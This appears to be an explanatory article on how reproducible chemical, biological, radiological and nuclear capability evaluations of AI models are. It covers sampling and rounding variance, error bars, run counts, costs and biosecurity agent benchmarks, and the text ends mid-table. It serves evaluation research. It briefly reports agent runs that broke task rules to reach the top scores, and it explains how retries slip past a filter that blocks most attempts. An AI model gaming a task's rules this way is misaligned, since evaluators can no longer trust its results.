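# Reproducibility of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations of AI models

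## What a CBRN evaluation measures and what it means to reproduce one

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) evaluations test whether an AI model has knowledge or skills that could help someone make or use weapons of these kinds. AI companies run them on their own models, usually before release, and government institutes and outside organisations run others. The results help companies decide whether to release a model, in what form, and with which safeguards. Meta, for example, tested its Code World Model, a programming model with 32 billion parameters, on biology and chemistry questions before publishing its weights, the numbers anyone can download to run the model. In its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta reported that the model scored at or below the level of three openly available models, and gave this as a reason for releasing it.

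Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, so it matters whether the scores behind a decision to release them can be reproduced. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide to automated testing, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation were "only beginning to emerge".

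### The kinds of test

Multiple-choice sets are the easiest evaluations to run and mark. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced a widely used public set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 4,157 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and no section on radiological or nuclear weapons. The set is a proxy because a public list of dangerous knowledge would itself be dangerous, so its questions cover knowledge that precedes it, is closely related to it or forms part of it. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, because a model that fails probably lacks the knowledge to help, while a model that passes may still be unable to put the pieces together in the right order.

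The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is harder and closer to practical laboratory work. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety built it from 322 questions about what has gone wrong in complicated virology experiments. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time of publication, scored 43.8%.

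For open questions, the model writes an answer, such as a diagnosis of a failed experiment, and a human expert or another language model marks it against a rubric. These questions are closer to what a user would ask, but the marker's errors also affect the score. Agent tasks go further by giving the model files and tools to use over many steps. Fourteen subject experts wrote the 107 tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), most of which include sequence files, structures, protocols or datasets that the model has to inspect.

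Uplift studies test people by having one group work on a problem with a model's help and another with only other sources. The uplift is the difference between the groups' results. The trial in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) had 527 red teams, or teams of testers who act as attackers. Repeating such a study requires recruiting new people, whereas a multiple-choice test can be repeated by rerunning a program.

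### One question, from prompt to score

A WMDP question starts from a threat model, an account of the stages someone must complete to build a weapon. A specialist writes a question about knowledge that one of those stages requires, and at least two experts from different organisations check it. For biology and chemistry, two more experts judge whether the question reveals anything sensitive. Li and colleagues moved 122 biology questions from the public set to a private one to avoid releasing sensitive information.

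A program then puts the question and its four options into a standard prompt, with no worked examples. In the original procedure, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest logit as the answer, without having the model write one. The published score is the percentage of items for which that letter matches the answer key, and guessing would give 25%.

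Meta also used WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, but had its Code World Model generate up to 65,536 tokens of text, with each token chosen partly at random. Two of the four models in the comparison sometimes gave their choice in the wrong format, so Meta had a language model extract the final letter before scoring. Meta averaged the results over several runs. It also tried various system prompts (standing instructions that come before the question) and reported the best result for each area. On the text-only biology and chemistry tests, the Code World Model did best without a system prompt.

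Applying the original WMDP procedure to the same model would use the same questions and answer key but still measure something else. Choosing the prompt with the best score creates a smaller problem. The best of several noisy scores is likely to be slightly inflated by chance, so a rerun with the highest-scoring prompt should on average score a little lower, even if nothing else has changed.

### Three ways of doing it again

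The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results have held up to checking, defines three kinds of repetition in *Artifact Review and Badging*. Repeatability means that researchers can reliably repeat their own computation. Reproducibility means that an independent group gets the same result with the original researchers' materials. Replicability means that an independent group gets the same result with materials it developed entirely by itself. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that ACM swapped the last two terms that year to match other sciences, so older papers may use them the other way round.

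The VCT could be reproduced in three ways. The team that ran the 322 questions could run them again. An outside laboratory could obtain the questions and settings and run the test itself. Or the outside laboratory could write new questions about failed virology experiments and test whether the model still outperforms the experts.

A repeat by the same team does little more than guard against a fluke, since any mistake in its code will still be there. An outsider with the same materials might catch the mistake, but only if the owner of the questions shares them, and Meta's report lists the VCT among its private tests. Only new questions test the broader claim about virology skill. Their results are also the hardest to interpret, because a lower score could mean either that the first result was wrong or that the new questions are harder.

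ACM's fuller definitions require the same measurement "with stated precision". A second score can therefore differ from the first, but only within a margin that someone has calculated and reported. Calculating that margin requires knowing where the differences come from.

### Why the same model gives different answers

The most obvious source of variation between runs is sampling. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how much weight the less likely tokens get, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most likely one. A fixed seed for the random number generator makes the draws repeatable. Neither measure guarantees that repeated runs will produce the same output.

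A model that always picks the token with the highest logit can still answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, because of rounding. Computers store these values with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition affects the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A graphics processor adds up many numbers for each token, and it splits the work according to how many requests it is handling together (the batch size). A different batch size changes the order of addition and so slightly changes the logits. If the top two tokens had almost equal logits, their ranking may switch, and everything the model writes after that point can change.

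Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that a language model's answers to the same prompt vary mainly because the server processes requests in batches. The batch depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, and it can change the order in which the software adds numbers. Many engineers had blamed parallel hardware, because processor cores finish in an unpredictable order, but the same multiplication on the same data gives bit-for-bit the same result every time. The company asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software whose order of addition does not depend on the batch, all 1,000 texts were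 identical, but a test load on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) agrees with this account and concludes that a seed controls the random draw, but rounding must be addressed separately in the serving software. An outside evaluator who uses a model through a company's interface can at most set the seed.

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured how often batching changes which token a model chooses. They compared 32,640 token choices by a very small model when texts were run alone and in batches of 32. In one experiment 62 choices changed, all among the 4.3% of steps where the top two logits were within 0.05 of each other. On one graphics processor, 320 choices changed with bfloat16, a common 16-bit format that keeps few digits, 45 with a more precise 16-bit format, and none with a 32-bit format.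 The effect can also disappear at some text lengths. In batches of 16, batching disturbed about 54% of the steps with texts of 384 tokens and none with texts of 512 tokens. A laboratory that checked only the longer texts would have wrongly concluded that its set-up was deterministic.

A model's answers can change in wording between runs without changing its score. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much scores varied when four models were run at temperature zero under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. The largest variation was for a small reasoning model on a short set of competition mathematics problems, where accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 points in bfloat16 and zero in 32 bits. On a larger mathematics set, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. The 9-point figure comes from a test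 with few items and very long answers, so it should not be used to estimate the variation on a test with several hundred items. By contrast, WMDP's original scoring reads off a single letter, so rounding can change the result for an item only if two letters almost tie.

Rounding may also matter above temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats it as a shift in the token probabilities, and Yuan and colleagues warn that averages over many sampled runs can still differ between machines.

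Researchers disagree about whether evaluators should set the temperature to zero. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, recommend it, together with a fixed seed. They put simple questions about compass directions to six models up to 30 times and found that these settings reduced the spread for most of them, so that more than three repeats were rarely necessary. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it unless the evaluator wants to study the model at temperature zero. The setting can change the expected score. If a model's probability of answering a true-or-false item correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1 across items, its expected score is 67%. At temperature zero it would always pass the items it is more likely than not to get right, and its expected score would rise to 75%. Blackwell and colleagues' data appear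 to show a similar effect, with GPT-3.5 Turbo going from 0.55 to 0.59 on their larger question set under the recommended settings. For a CBRN evaluation Miller has the better argument, since the evaluation is meant to show what the model would do for a user, and few users will have set the temperature to zero.

Some differences between runs are outside the evaluator's control. Blackwell and colleagues sent the same questions to what the documentation described as the same version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 90 times through Microsoft's interface and 90 times through OpenAI's. The mean scores were 0.833 and 0.840, a small difference but larger than chance would readily explain. They note that some interfaces can switch to a newer model version automatically, and that providers may change hardware and software without notice. An outsider who repeats a test six months later may therefore be testing a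 different system under the same name.

The score also depends on the prompt, tools, token limit and safeguards in the configuration. Refusals affect it too. In Meta's tests, an open OpenAI model refused 3–4% of the questions in two of the private biology sets. If the program marks a refusal as a wrong answer, the score falls even though the model's knowledge is unchanged, and a version with the same knowledge but a different filter will score differently. Automated graders add their own errors when answers are free text.

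### How far chance can move a score

Two of these sources, the randomness of each run and the choice of items, have a simple formula. Let p_i be the model's chance of passing item i on a single run. The result is then a weighted coin toss with variance p_i(1−p_i), which is zero for an item that the model always passes or always fails and reaches 0.25 for an item that could go either way. Averaging over K runs divides this by K, and averaging over n items divides it by n. The choice of items adds a part of its own, because another set of the same kind would have had other values of p_i. The variance of the mean score is

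Var(p_i)/n + E[p_i(1−p_i)]/(nK)

where E stands for the average over items. The expression on the left of the plus sign is the item variance and the one on the right is the run-to-run variance. Miller brought this decomposition, an old one in statistics, to language-model testing in 2024. He asks the reader to imagine that the items are a random draw from a much larger population of questions that nobody has seen.

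Which parts of the variance apply depends on the claim. If a company claims only that its model scores 45% on these 322 questions, a rerun will use the same questions with the same p_i, so only the run-to-run variance applies. If the company claims that the model can solve 45% of virology problems of this sort, the questions are a sample of those problems, so the item variance applies too.

An invented example shows the sizes. Take a test as long as the VCT, n = 322, with a mean score of 0.45 and an average p_i(1−p_i) of 0.10. A single pass-or-fail answer has a total variance of 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475, which leaves 0.1475 for Var(p_i). The standard error, the square root of the variance of the mean, is then as follows, in percentage points:

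| Runs per item (K) | Claim about these 322 items | Claim about all items of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| no limit | 0 | 2.1 |

Ten runs cost ten times as much as one. They cut the standard error by two thirds for a claim about the fixed set, but only from 2.8 to 2.2 percentage points for the broader claim. Collecting the same 3,220 answers from 3,220 different questions would reduce the error for the broader claim to 0.9 points. Adding that many questions is often not feasible, because questions written and checked by experts are expensive (WMDP cost over $200,000), while runs of a short multiple-choice test are cheap.

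The example also gives the "stated precision" that ACM asks for. If the same team runs the 322 items twice and scores each run separately, the two scores will be within about 5 points of each other 95% of the time. If an outsider writes 322 new items of the same kind and runs them once, the margin grows to nearly 8 points. A drop from 45% to 39% would therefore be surprising with the same items but not with new ones.

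A single run cannot show how much of the total variance comes from differences between questions and how much from inconsistent answers to the same question. The variance is 0.2475/322 whether the model is perfectly consistent on every question or inconsistent on all of them, and only repeated runs on the same questions can distinguish the two cases. Treating the 3,220 answers from ten runs as independent observations would give a standard error of 0.9 for the broader claim, when the right figure is 2.2. In its report, Meta acknowledges that its intervals combine the uncertainty from having a limited number of questions with the variation between repeated answers, so a reader can't tell from the interval alone how close a rerun on the same questions should come to the original score.

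The formula assumes that items are independent. When several questions share a passage or a scenario, a model tends to get them right or wrong together, and the true error is larger than the formula gives. On one reading-comprehension test, Miller found it to be three times as large. The formula also assumes that the items resemble a random draw, which is almost never true of a CBRN set. The WMDP team, for example, removed the most sensitive questions. When it checked the effect, two open models scored about as well on the 122 private biology questions as on the public ones, which is some reassurance, though both models were fairly small. The formula also doesn't account for a silent update, a changed filter or a biased grader. These shift every run in the same direction, so averaging over more runs does not remove the error.

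### NIST's mixed models

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST in February 2026 as report AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions that could have been in it.

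Their method is the generalized linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields that AI evaluators seldom use. In its usual form, it describes the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer as the AI model's ability plus an effect for the item's difficulty. The analyst treats the item difficulties as draws from a common distribution, and estimates both its spread and each AI model's ability from the data. The spread corresponds to the item variance, and the remaining variation between repeated answers to the same question is the run-to-run variance.

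Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 leading models and three public benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). None is a CBRN test, although GPQA-Diamond includes chemistry and biology questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's own summary, the usual method of dividing the standard deviation of the item scores by √n is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. In the invented example, this is the difference between 2.8 and 1.8. Among the 22 models, some pairs differed significantly on the fixed questions but not when the intervals accounted for the choice of questions. A release decision that rests on one model being no more capable than another, as Meta's did, could depend on which kind of interval is used.

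The mixed models gave much the same scores as simple averages, with narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about how difficulty varies, which the evaluator can partly check against the data. On GPQA-Diamond, the models' difficulty estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned. Expert judgement may therefore not be enough to build a second test of the same difficulty as a first.

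Two of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks show why the split matters for repetition. The tested models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid. Compared with the fallacies task, results on the penguin task varied less between attempts at the same question and more between questions. With equal numbers of questions and runs, rerunning the same questions would therefore change the average more on the fallacies task, while using a new set of questions would matter more on the penguin task. An outsider can't see this difference from the averages and needs the result of every run on every item.

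## Sixty thousand agent runs: how far scores move and what repetition costs

Agent tasks leave more room for chance than multiple-choice questions, because the model takes many steps and each one depends on those before it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the effect on scores by running agents repeatedly on the same 500 programming tasks, for 60,000 runs in all. The tasks, none of which involves CBRN knowledge, come from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in a real software project and automated tests check whether the fix works.

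### Ten runs of every configuration

An agent here is a model plus a scaffold, the program that gives the model its instructions, carries out its commands and returns the results. Bjarnason and colleagues combined three open models with two scaffolds. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is the same model trained further in coding, and Devstral 2 is a coding model with 123 billion parameters. The team wrote one of the scaffolds, nano-agent, themselves, so none of the models can have been trained with it. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers used it to train their model.

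Each of the six agents ran at its model's recommended temperature and at temperature zero, giving twelve configurations. Each configuration ran on all 500 tasks ten times. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the scores across the ten full runs, in percent.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
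| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral 2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral 2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. For example, Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym at temperature zero scored from 19.8% to 25.2%. This gap tends to widen with more runs, so the standard deviation is more useful for planning. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, which on 500 tasks corresponds to an average p_i(1−p_i) of about 0.11, close to the 0.10 in the invented example above.

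Temperature zero did not reduce the standard deviation of scores for any of the six agents, and for four of them the standard deviation was higher. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so these increases may be due to chance. But DeepSWE-preview's mean score fell by 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other, drops far too large to be due to chance. An evaluator who chose temperature zero to make the result reproducible would have badly understated this model's ability and still not had a repeatable score.

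Changing the scaffold moved Devstral 2's score even further, from 63.5% of the tasks solved with nano-agent to 34.9% with R2E-Gym. An outsider who repeats a test with a different scaffold can therefore get a score that differs from the original by far more than run-to-run variance would explain, and extra runs won't remove the difference.

### How two runs drift apart

Bjarnason and colleagues also compared the transcripts of repeated runs token by token. With nano-agent, two DeepSWE-preview runs on the same task first differed at a median of token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were token 9 and token 32. The first difference usually came within the first 1% of the transcript.

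One example is a request to change how Django, a web framework, loops over numbered pages. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one began searching for the relevant class, while the other began looking through Django's source code. The first run chose a file without checking that it was the right one, and inserted its code in a place that broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

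The rounding effects described earlier are enough to start such a split, and the tools an agent uses can add further differences. The paper suggests that longer tasks will amplify the variation, which is plausible, but the experiment did not vary task length and so could not test it. Both scaffolds also kept the whole conversation in context. Many commercial agents summarise older parts of it to save space, and these data don't show whether that makes scores more or less stable.

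### What carries over to CBRN tasks

The same mechanism should apply to CBRN agent tasks, because an agent that has to inspect a sequence file or repair a protocol also picks a first step, and that choice can change what it does next. The size of the effect may differ, since it depends on the number of tasks and on how many of them the model passes only some of the time. If the average p_i(1−p_i), where p_i is the model's chance of passing task i, were the same as in the coding study, the 107 tasks of BioSecBench-Refusal would give a standard deviation of 3.2 points, compared with 1.5 in that study. The score of a model that fails almost every task would vary much less. Free-text answers would also introduce grader errors, which SWE-bench avoids by using automated tests.

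How much scores vary between runs depends on the task. In *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests whether models can operate particle physics software, 231 of 280 combinations of model and task had the same pass-or-fail result in all five runs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of making programs run faster, covers eight more recent agents with three runs per task, and the standard deviations range from 0.6 to 3.9 points. The best agent scored between 32.7% and 40.2% but came first in every round. Steady rankings are little help with a CBRN threshold, because the evaluator needs to know whether one model's score is above it.

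Individual results can also change while the average stays the same. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate web interfaces, GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome between runs. In a CBRN test, some items are more worrying than others, so two runs with equal scores could justify different levels of concern.

### How many runs a comparison needs

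A power analysis works out how many measurements an experiment needs to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. Bjarnason and colleagues consider two systems, each with n full runs and a run-to-run standard deviation of σ. The difference between their mean scores then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ requires Δ to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, so

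n ≥ 2(2.80 σ/Δ)²

With σ = 1.5 points, a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each system and a 1-point difference takes 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. The results for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in the study are as follows:

| True difference | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

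The calculation assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. Eleven of the twelve configurations passed a normality test, but the test has little power with only ten runs. The calculation also treats the 500 tasks as fixed. Thirty-six runs can establish that one system is better on these tasks, but they don't reduce the item variance.

CBRN evaluators often compare a score with a fixed threshold instead of another system's score. The threshold has no noise, so the factor of 2 drops out of the formula, and 5 runs are enough for a 2-point margin and 18 for a 1-point margin. If a company ran its test only once, an outsider checking the published score cannot remove the noise in that run by adding more runs. At σ = 1.5, the smallest difference the outsider can reliably detect is then 4.2 points.

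With fewer items, each full run is noisier, so an evaluator needs more runs. Detecting a 2-point difference on 107 tasks with the same p_i(1−p_i) would take 42 runs. The total number of task attempts is around 4,500 per system in both cases. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) tested six combinations of agent and model on a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each combination 52 times. Telling the agents apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, and comparisons based on three runs put the weaker combination ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

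NIST's draft guide to automated testing treats the number of runs per item as a choice that balances cost against uncertainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that repetition should be a basic requirement, and its writers used five runs per task in their own research. At the coding study's median standard deviation, five runs of each system can detect a difference of about 2.7 points. Five runs is therefore a sensible minimum for many purposes, but too few to support a claim that a new model is one point better than the last.

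### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated runs also show how success is spread over attempts, which an average cannot. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If a model passes a task with probability p on each independent attempt, these are 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of the coding tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. For Devstral 2 with nano-agent, the three figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%.

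Suppose one model always solves the same 5% of a set of dangerous tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 5% chance of solving each task on every attempt. Both would score about 5% on a single run. After 20 attempts per task, the first would still have solved 5% of the tasks, but the second would have solved about 64% at least once.

The researchers at Princeton University are mainly concerned with whether an agent succeeds every time. They tested 14 leading models and found that reliability had improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy had risen steadily. This matters to a business that wants to leave an agent unsupervised. Unreliability is less reassuring when the concern is misuse, because someone who wants a harmful result can try again and keep the attempt that worked. The at-least-once rate is therefore usually more relevant to a misuse threshold.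 The every-time rate matters for safeguards. A filter that blocks a request 95% of the time has a 64% chance of letting it through at least once in 20 tries, if its errors are independent.

The argument is weak because it requires the person to recognise which attempt worked. A programmer can run the tests, but someone with five different laboratory protocols may have no way to tell which is right except by trying them, which takes time and materials. In that case, the at-least-once rate is an upper limit on the help the model gives, and the average success rate may be closer to what the person gets. Evaluators should set k to the number of attempts a realistic user could check, and say how the user would check them.

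Counting the best attempt also rewards cheating. Ten of the 312 repeated runs by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka broke the task's rules about data, and they included the seven highest scores. Without those ten runs, the best score fell from 0.829 to 0.770, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the averages barely changed. If an evaluator reports at-least-once success, someone needs to read the successful transcripts.

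### What the tokens cost

The coding study used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 for each attempt at a task. None of the three models could handle a conversation longer than 256,000 tokens, so the total presumably counts the conversation again each time the scaffold sends it back to the model. Most of the tokens would then be input. At that rate, nine full runs of 500 tasks would take about 1.9 billion tokens for one system, and 36 would take about 7.7 billion.

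Providers usually charge more for output than for input. At illustrative prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, thirty-six full runs would cost about $9,200 if 95% of the tokens were input. Many providers also cache recent input and charge less when it is sent again. If 90% of the input came from the cache at a tenth of the price, the cost would fall to about $3,300. At five times these prices, the totals would be about $46,000 and $16,500.

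Costs at list prices vary just as widely. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated that the same job, on the same model from the same provider, cost $0.08 a run through the pi agent and $1.86 through Claude Code, mostly because the provider served different shares of the input from its cache. At those rates, the 18,000 attempts in 36 full runs would cost between $1,400 and $33,500. Their task was different, so these totals are only order-of-magnitude estimates, but they suggest that an evaluator should check how the scaffold uses the cache before cutting the number of runs.

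Cost limits how often outside evaluators can repeat their runs. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) repeated 17 of its 32 combinations of benchmark and method and ran the other 15 once. Running all 32 three times would have taken 96 benchmark runs and cost about $7,500. Bjarnason and colleagues used about 3,500 hours of graphics processor time for the two smaller models alone, and acknowledge that the cost of repetition is a concern for universities. At the lower prices above, $7,500 would be enough for 36 runs of one system, but not for ten models on several tests.

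A few thousand dollars for repeat runs is small compared with the cost of building a CBRN test. WMDP's questions cost more than $200,000. A developer testing its own model also does not pay list prices, so cost is a much weaker reason for a developer to run a test only once than it is for a university.

### A cyber benchmark with one run per task

In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) tested how ten models respond to requests that could help either defend or attack computer systems. The benchmark has 430 tasks, each with three phases: explaining a vulnerability, demonstrating it and turning it into a working attack. Each model attempted each of the 1,290 phases once, with up to 5 million tokens per phase, so a single pass by one model could use up to 6.45 billion tokens. That is nearly as much as 36 average runs of SWE-bench Verified. Actual use was lower, partly because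 five of the seven closed models refused every request in the second and third phases. A generous token budget gives an agent a fair chance at a hard task, but it also makes each repeat more expensive.

Saebo and colleagues ran each model once and reported no error bars, citing limited resources. They add that their main results average over many tasks, which reduces the influence of any one output. This is a fair defence of the overall figures. If the phases varied as much as the coding tasks did, chance would move a score over all 1,290 phases by only about 0.9 points, and by even less for the models that refused everything in two of the phases. Providers' filters and automatic switches to another model accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, so a filter change is more likely than sampling to prevent those results from being repeated.

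The defence is weaker for the small experiments in the same paper. In one, the researchers gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a working demonstration of each vulnerability and counted how many attacks it then completed. Successes rose from 14 to 17 out of 24 at the second-highest of four risk levels, and from 15 to 26 out of 27 at the highest. On the same assumption about variation, the difference between two single runs of 24 tasks has a standard deviation of about 2.3 tasks, so the increase of three may well be chance, though the increase of 11 is almost certainly too large for that.

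A single run is enough to calculate one kind of error bar, so limited resources do not explain why error bars are missing. The main results in *ComponentBench* also come from single runs, but the paper reports 95% intervals calculated with a bootstrap. This method draws tasks at random from the results, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score thousands of times, without further model runs. The intervals show how uncertain the score is as a measure of tasks of this kind, but they can't separate the item variance from the run-to-run variance.

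*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) proves that, when an evaluator can write many variants of a task but has a fixed number of runs, running each variant once gives the smallest error. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) recommends a pilot of two or three runs to measure the variation, then using the rest of the budget on new problems. This is sound advice for claims about a whole class of tasks. CBRN evaluators can follow it only in part, since experts must write and check new items, but anyone who can run the test at all can run a pilot.

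### Shorter tests

If items are hard to add, an evaluator can try to get by with fewer of them and use the savings for repeats. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how much each item reveals. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, use a version that adds a discrimination value to the ability and difficulty of NIST's mixed models. This value expresses how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. The probability of a given response is

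P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b the item's difficulty and a its discrimination. The information from an item is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when the item discriminates sharply and the model could go either way. In an adaptive test, the program estimates θ after every answer and picks the remaining item with the most information at that level. An evaluator can also choose one fixed short set for all models.

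Spagliardi and colleagues tried this on six safety benchmarks, including the 1,273 biology questions of WMDP, for which they had answers from 29 models. An adaptive test of 78 questions, 6% of the set, ranked ten held-out models in nearly the same order as the full test (rank correlation 0.90). But 78 questions picked at random reached 0.86, and the fixed short sets reached between 0.81 and 0.87. Most of the reduction on WMDP is therefore possible because a rough ranking doesn't need many questions, and choosing them carefully adds little. On SafetyBench, a large multiple-choice set, random selection did better than the adaptive method once the subsets were large.

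A CBRN threshold also requires an accurate score rather than a good ranking. For a score near 50%, the standard error is 5.7 points on a random set of 78 questions, against 1.4 on all 1,273. Item response theory can narrow the gap, but only if the new model resembles the older ones used to estimate the questions' difficulty and discrimination. The fixed sets have a more serious problem. Before choosing them, the researchers removed questions on which the models hardly differed, including any that every earlier model had got wrong. A dangerous-capability test should detect the first model to answer such a question correctly, but the short test would miss it.

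The savings are also largest on multiple-choice questions, where they matter least because those questions are cheap to run. Spagliardi and colleagues worked only with items answered in a single reply and left agent tasks to future research. Fitting the method to a private CBRN agent test would require results from many models on every task, which the developer of a new test does not have.

### Extra runs where results vary

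Evaluators can also reduce the number of runs by keeping every item but repeating only those whose results vary. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) ran one coding agent five times on each of 32 combinations of a task and a simulated user. The agent passed 15 combinations every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. An evaluator who planned 36 runs of each combination but repeated only those 16 after the fifth run would need 656 attempts instead of 1,152, or 43% fewer. The reduction would be larger for *HEPToolBench 1.2*, where only 49 of 280 combinations varied over five runs.

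*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) describes a program that chooses each new run based on the failures so far and how much harm a failure would do. It was tested on 824 recorded runs of airline customer-service tasks. With 50 runs, the program found 86% of the failures that a perfect choice of runs would have found, weighted by importance, compared with 25% when the runs were spread evenly. A CBRN evaluator could use the same method to look for dangerous successes instead of harmful failures. The share of successes in such a search would not be a fair estimate of the model's success rate, though, because the program would favor runs where success seemed more likely.

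Both methods can miss an item on which success is rare. A model with a 10% chance of success on an item will fail it five times in a row 59% of the time, and the evaluator will then record a stable failure and stop. Yet someone who made ten attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. This mistake has little effect on the average score but a larger one on the at-least-once rate, which a misuse threshold usually depends on. To be 95% confident that the chance of success on an item is below 10%, an evaluator needs 29 failures in a row. At the coding study's average token use per run, that takes about 12 million tokens per item, or 1.3 billion for a test of 107 tasks. An evaluator who can't run that many attempts on every item can still do so on the few where a single success would be most alarming.

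## Biosecurity agent tasks checked by program

In some biosecurity tests, as in SWE-bench Verified, a program checks whether the agent has succeeded. The same output always gets the same verdict, so if two runs score differently, the difference comes from the agent or its configuration. LatchBio, a San Francisco company, and SecureBio, which helped build the Virology Capabilities Test, have each published such suites and ran every task more than once.

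### Three runs of 111 tasks

In *BioSecBench-Function*, Wang, Xu and colleagues tested whether agents can work out from experimental data what a virus, bacterium or toxin does. Eight specialists built the 111 tasks from published datasets. Fifty-six tasks concern viruses, 35 bacteria, 9 toxins and 11 something else. The agent receives files of measurements, protein structures or sequences and returns its conclusion in a fixed format. The grading program accepts a number within a set tolerance, a list that overlaps enough with the correct one, or a category that matches. If a task asks for several things, all of them must be right. An answer the program can't read counts as a failure.

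The 7,326 runs cover 111 tasks, each run three times in each of 22 configurations. The configurations use only 11 models, because nine models ran in two or three scaffolds. The main score, which leaves out refusals, ranged from 25.4% to 50.3% across configurations and averaged 37.6%. The table shows six of the configurations, with scores in percent.

| Model and scaffold | Score without refusals | Score with refusals as failures | Runs refused |
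|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 50 | 42 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5, Mini-SWE-Agent | 45 | 41 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Pi | 45 | 31 | 31 |
| Grok 4.6, Grok Build | 44 | 44 | 1 |
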